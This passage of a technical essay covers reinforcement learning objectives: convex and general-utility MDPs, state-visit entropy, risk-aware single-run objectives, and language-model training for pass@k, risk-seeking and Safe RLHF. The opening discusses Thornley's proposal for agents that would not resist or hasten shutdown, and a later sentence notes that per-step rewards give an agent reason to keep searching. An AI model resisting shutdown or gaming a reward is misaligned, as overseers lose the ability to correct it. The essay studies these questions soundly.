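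Incomplete preferences may also be desirable. Elliott Thornley and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train agents that lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, so that they would have no reason to resist or hasten a shutdown. An ordinary sum of rewards cannot express this, because it either favours one length or makes the agent exactly indifferent, in which case a tiny bonus for either length would make the agent prefer it.

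A reward that depends on earlier runs can at least produce the corresponding behaviour. Suppose an agent collects coins in a series of two runs and chooses between a short and a long trajectory in each. Its reward for each run is the fraction it collects of the coins available at the chosen length, halved in the second run if it repeats the length it chose in the first. An agent that collects every coin and cannot remember the first run gets a total of 1.5 if it always chooses the same length. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability p in each run, its average total is 1.5 + p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Doubling the coins on the long trajectory does not change this, because the reward is based on the fraction collected.

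This agent maximises an ordinary expected total over the series, so its random choice is not in itself evidence of a missing preference. If it could remember the first run, it would alternate and get a total of 2. The design also requires someone to know how many coins are available at each length, which is easy in a small grid and much harder in an environment that nobody has fully explored.

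## Objectives defined by how often states are visited

The coin-collecting agent randomises because its reward in one run depends on what it did in the run before. Other goals call for varied behaviour more directly, such as having a robot spread its time evenly over a building or divide its time between tasks as a human expert does. These goals are defined in terms of the occupancy measure itself.

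The standard expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, but a curved objective can have its maximum between the corners of the feasible set. In a convex MDP, the goal is to maximise a concave function of the occupancy measure or minimise a convex one. In a general-utility MDP, the function can have any shape. Multiplying the occupancy measure by 1 − γ makes the visit frequencies add up to 1.

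### A target between the corners

Suppose an agent starts in the left of two rooms and at each step either stays or moves to the other room, with γ = 0.8. Let x be the discounted share of its time that it spends on the left. A demonstrator has x = 1/3, and the designer wants the agent's frequencies to be as close to the demonstrator's as possible. With squared distances, the objective is

−(x − 1/3)² − ((1 − x) − 2/3)² = −2(x − 1/3)².

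| Policy | x | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | 1 | −0.889 |
| always move | 0.556 | −0.099 |
| move right, then stay there | 0.2 | −0.036 |
| always leave the left room, leave the right one with probability 1/4 | 0.333 | 0 |

The first three rows cover everything a stationary deterministic policy can do here. Every stationary policy that achieves the target randomises in at least one room.

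No fixed reward can make such a policy the only optimal one. If the left room has the higher reward, the agent should always stay there. If the right room has the higher reward, the agent should move there and stay. If the rewards are equal, all policies are equally good. Adding rewards for actions doesn't help, because a linear function that is highest at a point between corners is equally high at some corner. Any fixed reward that makes the desired policy optimal therefore also makes a deterministic policy with the wrong x optimal.

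The best-known objective of this type is the entropy of state visits, −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the frequency of state s. It is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes it as a goal for an agent that has no reward yet and should learn what its environment makes possible. In the two-room example, the agent maximises the entropy if it always leaves the left room and leaves the right one with probability 3/4.

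As in a constrained MDP, the agent doesn't need memory to act optimally from a given starting state, but no single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. If the agent starts on the right, the policy in the last row of the table gives x = 1/6, and no stationary policy gives 1/3 from both rooms. An agent that recalculated its policy after moving right would therefore change its plan.

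### Solving the problem as a series of ordinary MDPs

If the model is small and its transition probabilities are known, the designer can maximise the concave function subject to the balance constraints of the usual linear programme. This is a convex optimisation problem, and there are efficient methods for solving it.

Improving the action probabilities directly is less reliable, because the objective is not concave in them. Suppose the agent always leaves the left room. If it never leaves the right room, x is 0.2, and if it always leaves the right room, x is 0.556. If it leaves the right room half of the time, x is 0.429 rather than 0.378, the average of the two values. Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example that averaging two policies can produce a policy whose entropy is lower than the average of their entropies.

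Their algorithm instead keeps a mix of policies and needs only a method for solving ordinary MDPs and a way to estimate visit frequencies. In each round, it estimates the frequencies of the current mix and gives every state a reward equal to the derivative of the objective with respect to that state's frequency. It then finds an optimal policy for these rewards and adds it to the mix with a small weight. For entropy, the reward is −log d(s) − 1, so the least visited states have the highest rewards.

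The reward is −2(x − 1/3) in the left room and 2(x − 1/3) in the right room. The table starts from the policy that always stays on the left and, for simplicity, weights all policies in the mix equally. Hazan and colleagues instead give each new policy the same small weight.

| Policies in the mix | x | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Policy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.33 | 1.33 | move right, stay |
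| 2 | 0.60 | −0.53 | 0.53 | move right, stay |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.27 | move right, stay |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.13 | move right, stay |
| 5 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.05 | move right, stay |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | any |

Every policy that the algorithm added, including the last, gives x = 0.2 on its own. The designer therefore has to either keep the whole mix and draw one of the six policies at random for each run, or convert the mix's occupancy measure into a single stationary policy. Here, that stationary policy leaves the left room with probability 1/2 at each step and never leaves the right one.

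For smooth objectives, the number of rounds that guarantees an error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/ε and does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because its derivative is unbounded as a frequency approaches zero, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. The guarantee then depends on the number of states, and it is very loose. For 50 states and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 12 million rounds.

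An agent can also have an entropy close to the maximum without visiting every state. If it divides its time equally among 46 of 50 states, its entropy is only 0.08 below the maximum. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore advises against using entropy when the aim is to visit every state-action pair at least once, and instead maximises the smallest of the terms that entropy adds together.

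The changing rewards can also be seen as an opponent's moves in a game. The value of a concave function at any point is the lowest value its tangents take there, and each tangent is a constant plus the expected return for some fixed reward. Maximising the function is therefore the same as maximising this sum while an opponent chooses the tangent, and so the reward, to make it as low as possible. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) describes work from 2021 that treats the problem as a game between a policy player and a cost player. In the two-room example, the opponent's best choice is equal rewards. Every policy is then a best reply, as with the best λ in a constrained MDP, but only a policy with x = 1/3 leaves the opponent nothing to gain by changing the rewards.

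### Average visits and visits in one run

The mix of six policies matches the demonstrator only on average. In one run out of six the agent never leaves the left room, and in the other five it leaves at once and never returns, so no single run has x = 1/3.

This difference does not matter for a sum of rewards, because the average of a linear function equals the function of the average. For a concave function such as entropy, the value at the average frequencies is at least as high as the average value over runs, and can be much higher. Mutti and colleagues argue that convex reinforcement learning usually optimises the value at the average frequencies, although designers often care about the average value over runs, for instance when they will run a trading strategy only once.

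Suppose a robot starts in the left or right room with equal probability, enters the corridor between them, and then chooses a room to enter. Each run has three visits, and the aim is to spread them evenly across the two rooms and the corridor.

| Choice in the corridor | Entropy of the average visits | Average entropy of one run |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| toss a coin | 1.10 | 0.87 |
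| enter the room not yet seen | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Choosing the next room by coin flip maximises the entropy of the average visits. But half of the time the coin sends the robot back to the room it came from, and the entropy of the visits in that run is only 0.64. A policy that remembers the first room avoids this, while no memoryless policy can raise the average entropy of a single run above 0.87. The entropy of the average visits is the same for the coin flip and the policy with memory.

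The two objectives also differ in the axioms they satisfy. The entropy of a single run is a utility assigned to a trajectory, so its expected value satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The entropy of the average visits violates independence. A run spent entirely on the left and a run spent entirely on the right both have zero entropy, so the designer should be indifferent between them. But a coin toss between the two runs has an entropy of log 2, while a coin toss that gives the left run either way has zero entropy.

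To optimise the single-run objective, Mutti and colleagues treat every history as a state and give the value of the whole objective as a reward at the last step. The resulting ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so an agent that remembers its history does not need to randomise. With three states and six steps, there are already 729 possible sequences of states. If all steps have equal weight, though, the order of the visits does not affect the objective, and the agent needs only the present state and the number of visits to each state so far. After six steps, there are 28 possible combinations of these counts.

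A memoryless agent in this problem is like an agent that cannot observe the full state, because it sees which room it is in but not the visit counts.

Mutti and colleagues also bound the loss from optimising average visits when the agent will have only n runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n),

where T is the number of steps, S the number of states and L a limit on how fast the objective changes with the frequencies. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss disappears over many runs. It says little about small n. For two states, 12 steps and δ = 0.1, it only drops below 2L, which the loss can never exceed anyway, after more than 14,000 runs.

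The examples from Mutti and colleagues are better evidence that the loss is real. They computed the optimal policies for both objectives in three tiny environments and simulated 1,000 runs of each. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the policy with memory visited the states equally often in every run, while the policy for average visits randomised in all three states and sometimes failed to visit them equally. In an imitation task with 12 steps and target frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3, the policy with memory matched the expert exactly in every run. The policy with memory also did better in the third task, an investment problem with CVaR as the objective. Mutti and colleagues chose these environments to be as simple as possible, so the results show that the gap can be large but not how often it is large.

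Their paper lists linear constraints among the cases where the number of runs makes no difference. This is correct when the constraint limits the average cost, but not when the limit applies to every run, as it does in UCP.

The gap can also close within a single run if the run is long and the agent can always return to every state, because the frequencies then approach their averages. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies the entropy of the visits in one such run, weighting every step equally. With discounting, the early steps keep most of the weight however long the run lasts, so the frequencies remain random. They also remain random if the agent can get stuck.

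### Risk in a single run

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot exploring three rooms in a row, where moving from the second to the third may damage it beyond repair. One policy alternates between the first two rooms and always gets the same middling result. The other tries to reach the third room and usually does better, but sometimes does much worse.

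Suppose the cautious policy has an entropy of 0.69 in every run, and the bold one has 1.10 with probability 0.9 and 0.20 otherwise. The bold policy has the higher mean, 1.01. Santos and colleagues rank policies by the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, applied to the objective value of a run instead of its total reward. With β = 1, the bold policy's certainty equivalent is 0.96, which is above the cautious policy's 0.69, so the robot should try the third room. With β = 5, it falls to 0.64, so the robot should stay with the first two rooms.

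For an ordinary sum of rewards, optimal policies under this risk measure need no memory beyond the time step. Here they do, because as β approaches zero the problem becomes maximising the expected single-run objective, and Santos and coauthors showed in 2025 that policies with memory can be strictly better for that objective.

One method adds the running occupancy to the state. When the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the entry for that pair increases by γᵗ. The process stops after H steps and incurs a single cost, which is the objective evaluated at the final frequencies. Stopping early adds at most 8Lγᴴ to the loss.

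 For L = 4 (their value for squared-distance imitation) and γ = 0.9, 77 steps bring this bound below 0.01.

Because of the discount weights, the running occupancy depends on the order of visits as well as their number, so the larger model has about as many states as there are histories, which is too many to solve in advance. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many runs from the agent's current situation and concentrates on the actions that look best so far. They prove that its estimate converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows. The bound on stopping early requires a finite L. Entropy has a finite L only if no frequency is close to zero, and in a single run many frequencies are exactly zero.

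The main tests used a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent can get stuck on difficult squares. The first task is to explore the grid evenly, and the second is to imitate a demonstrator who never gets stuck. Lower objective values are better in both tasks.

| Task | β | Mean cost | Highest cost in 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploration | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| exploration | 1000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| imitation | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
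| imitation | 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| imitation | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

In both tasks, a high β roughly halved the worst cost and nearly doubled the mean cost. The cautious explorer headed for a corner without difficult squares. The cautious imitator avoided difficult squares for about 40 steps and visited them later, when discounting gave getting stuck less weight. In a third task, an agent gathered two resources near enemies. With β = 8 it was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it brought back nothing or only the less important resource.

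Santos and colleagues had an earlier method to compare with only for an ordinary sum of costs, where their search closely matched an exact solution. The worst of 128 runs is also a noisy measure. The results show that β has the intended effect, but they do not show how close the policies on the large grids are to optimal.

### When the transitions depend on the visits

A convex MDP has a nonlinear objective but an ordinary environment. In a nonlinear Markov decision problem, the rewards and transition probabilities at each step also depend on the probability distribution over states at that step. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (Dieker, Hackman and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to control queues. In an exact model of a queue, the state may have to include how long each customer has already been in service. The paper's approximation has a far smaller state, but its transition probabilities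 depend on the current distribution.

A traffic example shows what changes. Let a share y of drivers take a short road, which is worth 10 − 8y to each of them because of congestion, while a long road is always worth 5. The average worth is

y(10 − 8y) + 5(1 − y) = 5 + 5y − 8y²,

which is highest at y = 5/16. At that point the short road is worth 7.5 to a driver who takes it, so an ordinary Bellman equation would send more drivers there. Each additional driver, however, costs the others 8y = 2.5 in total. Subtracting this gives 5, the same as for the long road.

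The gradient formula of Dieker and colleagues contains a correction of this kind at every step, so the numbers used to improve the policy are no longer the values of states and actions. Even with the correction, repeatedly switching to the best action may never converge. The short road's corrected worth is 10 when nobody is on it, so everyone should take it, but it falls to −6 once everyone does, so everyone should leave. Their algorithm therefore changes the action probabilities gradually.

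In the traffic example, rewards depend on the distribution but transitions do not, so the problem is still concave in the visit frequencies. If transitions also depend on the distribution, choosing between two policies at random no longer produces the average of their visit frequencies, because each policy changes the environment in which the other operates. The method of Hazan and colleagues relies on that averaging.

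Dieker and colleagues consider only memoryless policies that can depend on the time step, and they do not guarantee a global optimum. In a pricing problem for a single queue with changing demand, they report finding policies within 1–2% of the theoretical optimum in seconds on one processor. Penalties for missing waiting-time targets made the problem much harder, and finding what they describe as a high-quality policy took about a minute.

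## What changes when the agent is a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then often improve it by reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token.

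### Tokens, answers and turns

Developers can divide the model's output into steps in three ways.

| One step is | State | Transition | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a token | the prompt and all tokens so far | adds the new token | score of the finished answer |
| a whole answer | the prompt | ends the process | score of the answer |
| a turn | all earlier messages and tool outputs, and the current query | adds the response and the environment's reply, which can involve chance | score of the final result, sometimes with rewards for single turns |

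*CPGD* (2025) defines the MDP both with tokens as actions and with whole answers as actions. If a whole answer is one action, the MDP has a single step, which *SeeUPO* (2026) describes as a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, acts once and gets a reward. Treating each turn as an action suits agents that search the web, run code or talk to a user.

When the only reward is a score for the finished answer, the simplest training method makes the same update whether each token or the whole answer counts as one action. It raises the log probability of each answer in proportion to its score, and that log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The choice of action matters once developers estimate the value of unfinished answers, limit how far each action's probability may move, or reward intermediate steps.

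The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes rewards that come only at the end, both for single answers and for agents with many turns. A program can check a final answer or test finished code, but nobody knows how much each of several thousand tokens contributed. Developers often leave this reward undiscounted, because every answer ends, which keeps the return finite, and because discounting would make long correct answers nearly worthless. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 after 2,000 tokens would be worth about two billionths. With the same discount per turn, it would be worth 0.90 after ten turns.

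Some developers add rewards for intermediate steps, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) writes the objective for agents as a discounted sum that includes these rewards. They carry the same risk as the bonus that kept the bicycle rider going in circles, because an agent that earns a point for every successful search has a reason to keep searching.

### What the transcript records

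A language model reads the whole transcript before each token, so its policy depends on history by construction. The transcript also shows how many tokens the model has written, so the policy can depend on the time step without a separate clock. If answers have a maximum length, the fundamental theorem guarantees a deterministic policy that is optimal after every possible transcript. But training can visit only a tiny share of these transcripts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ transcripts of just ten tokens.

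Objectives that need memory become easier to use. An agent on the two roads whose goal is to finish with at least 7 can check the transcript to see which road it took. The final score can be any function of the transcript, such as the largest reward, and training needs only that score, not a Bellman equation that splits it into rewards. The designer's preferences over transcripts therefore have to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but not memorylessness or additivity. However, the model can use only the facts that appear in its text. If the training program records the 5 from the better road but never shows it to the model, the model cannot use it.

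For an agent with tools, the state also includes facts that aren't in the transcript, such as the contents of an unopened file. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) therefore models such tasks as POMDPs. In principle the transcript determines the right belief about these hidden facts, but the model has to infer that belief and may get it wrong.

A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. If developers cut old messages or replace them with a summary, the agent may end up like the one in the corridor that couldn't tell whether it had the key. Kar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose user replies "yes", which means nothing without the earlier conversation. Their chatbot would record the user's intent, the things already mentioned and the status of the dialogue. If a language model writes its own summaries, each summary is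 another action, so developers can use the final score to train it too. However, this feedback is very indirect, because a missing detail may matter only hundreds of steps later.

### Which step deserves the credit

Suppose a coding agent starts with a 0.5 chance of success. In its first turn it finds the right file, which raises the chance to 0.8. It then makes a bad edit, which lowers the chance to 0.2. Its last turn fails to repair the damage, so the chance falls to 0. The changes in value are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to −0.5, the final reward of 0 minus the initial value of 0.5. Shaping bonuses add up in the same way when the potential is the value of the state.

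Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, estimates such changes with a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished transcript. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that training and maintaining the critic can require substantial extra computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a trajectory then gets the same credit, as *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) points out.

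If half of the coding agent's runs succeed, GRPO assigns an advantage of −1 to every token of each failed run, including any tokens that led it to the right file. Finding the file still earns credit over many runs, because runs that find it succeed more often, but each update is noisier.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, tested GRPO with small Qwen models on a simulated online shop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training often collapsed abruptly, especially when the model reasoned at length, and they found PPO more stable. They also argue that a critic in such tasks should not treat each token as a step, because the transcript grows by one token at a time within a response but by a whole block of tool output between responses, and predicting values across both kinds of transition makes the critic less accurate. Their critic predicts one value per turn instead, and they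 report better results with it. The experiments covered only two tasks and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they are limited evidence for larger agents.

### At least one success in k attempts

When a program can check answers, a user can let the model try several times and keep any answer that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

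1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This measure is called pass@k, and pass@1 equals p. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an early paper on training directly for pass@k.

Pass@k is not a sum over attempts, because a second success adds nothing. Like the entropy of state visits, it can make randomising strictly better. Suppose the answer to a question is X or Y with equal probability, and the model cannot tell which. One attempt succeeds half the time whatever the model does. With two independent attempts, always answering X still succeeds half the time, but choosing at random each time succeeds three quarters of the time. If the model could read its first attempt and knew it had failed, it would try the other answer next and always succeed.

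For a single problem with a known correct answer, pass@k rises whenever p does, so the two objectives favour the same policy. They differ when one model has to solve many problems, because training on pass@k weights an increase in p on each problem by the slope of pass@k with respect to p, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that if every score is 0 or 1, several common algorithms maximise an increasing function of p, the probability that the model answers a problem correctly, averaged over problems. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximises p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, approximately maximises log p, and GRPO approximately maximises 2 arcsin √p.

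| Function | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| log p (rejection sampling) | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| pass@8 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole row, so only the ratios within a row matter. Pass@8 gives a problem with p = 0.1 about 61 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, while log p gives it 5 times.

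Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A flexible enough model would reach p = 1 on every problem under all of them, and none of them helps if the model never produces a correct answer. With p = 0.001, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. They also say the practical effects are hard to predict when there are many problems, so the question needs experiments.

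### What training for pass@k does

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained small open models with 16 attempts per problem. Their method estimates the gradient of pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. The table compares the results, in per cent, of training for pass@1 and training for pass@8.

| Model and test | pass@1 after training for 1 | pass@1 after training for 8 | pass@16 after training for 1 | pass@16 after training for 8 |
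|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by about 1.5 to 4. Small differences in these results may be noise. For a fixed model, each extra attempt adds at most as much as the one before, so going from 8 to 16 attempts should add at most twice as much as going from 4 to 8. When Llama was trained for pass@4 on coding, it added about eight times as much, 2.74 points compared with 0.34.

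On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for pass@8 improved both measures. The weights alone do not explain the difference, because when p is close to 0 on every problem, all the weights are close to 8, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Walder and Karkhanis think better exploration is the likely reason. They also found that a model could keep its pass@1 and still gain on pass@k if it trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards.

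Pass@1 can fall even though both objectives favour a higher p on every problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that all problems share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises p from 0.10 to 0.15 on a hard problem and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 on an easy one. Average pass@1 falls from 0.50 to 0.475, but average pass@8 rises from 0.78 to 0.86, because eight attempts at the easy problem still almost always include a success.

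Across five runs, training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for pass@8 raised its pass@8 on 500 held-out mathematics problems from 83.8% to 85.5%, but lowered its pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives were slightly aligned at the start and increasingly opposed later, as the explanation predicts. A separate test on two larger models also found opposed gradients, but it used only very easy and very hard problems, which probably exaggerates the conflict. A developer whose users get one attempt from the model should therefore measure pass@1 throughout such training.

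### Risk-seeking training

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise the certainty equivalent of exponential utility for each problem. With the sign of β reversed, so that a positive β favours high scores, this is

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)],

where r is the score.

If scores are 0 or 1, E[e^(βr)] equals 1 + p(e^β − 1), which is linear in p, so exponential utility alone would change nothing. The extra weight on hard problems comes from taking the logarithm for each problem before averaging. With β = 2, the slopes at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 1.9, 0.76 and 0.47. Unlike pass@8, this objective still gives noticeable weight to problems the model usually solves.

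Jiang and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, the method of Walder and Karkhanis, and a pass@k method by Mahdavi and colleagues. The table gives average results, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Training | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
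| risk-seeking | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 | 36.6 | – | – |

Risk-seeking training improved pass@32 without the drop in pass@1 that Barakat and colleagues observed. Its advantage over direct pass@k training is less clear, because Mahdavi and colleagues' method had a higher pass@32 on both models.

The way an objective is implemented can apparently matter as much as the objective itself. Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse than plain GRPO on both measures, contrary to their own results. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the method never giving negative credit to wrong answers, which made the model's answers lose variety quickly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose credits average zero, to make training more stable.

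With several hundred attempts per problem, some models trained with GRPO solved fewer problems than they did before training. Risk-seeking training avoided this for three of the five models tested, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

A larger β is not always better. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the agent started near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. It stayed near the worse action for β below 4 and found the best one for β of 4 or more, but very large values slowed learning. For the language models, Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2. *CurveRL* (2026) argues that the best choice within this family depends on the designer's attitude to risk.

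### Limits on harmful answers

Programs cannot check whether an answer is helpful or harmful the way they can check a sum, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If people give one overall verdict per comparison, they also decide how to trade helpfulness against harm.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They maximised the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost, using a Lagrange multiplier that they adjusted during training. If a whole answer is one action, this is a constrained MDP with a single step.

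Because the limit applies to the average cost, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Safe RLHF gives harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs, so three answers with costs of 2, −1 and −1 meet a limit of 0. A designer can prevent this by counting only the positive costs, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires do with costs above a budget. However, their tests on simulated robots provide little evidence of how well this would work with a learned cost model for text.

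A fixed penalty for harm is simpler, but it interacts with another common penalty. Developers often subtract c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward, to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. The optimal policy is then no longer deterministic. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward before the divergence term is subtracted.

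This policy makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, c is 1, and a harmful answer scores 5 points less than any other. The optimal policy still gives a harmful answer about once in 15,000 attempts. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts is 49%, by the same formula as pass@k.

A strict priority for safety would require the lowest possible risk. Training alone can hardly bring that risk to zero, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, and a learned cost model also makes mistakes. For some harms, a designer can remove the dangerous action, such as by not giving the agent a tool that deletes files. The result is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so its optimal policies are as simple as before. Removing actions does not work for harmful answers, because they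 consist of the same words as harmless ones.
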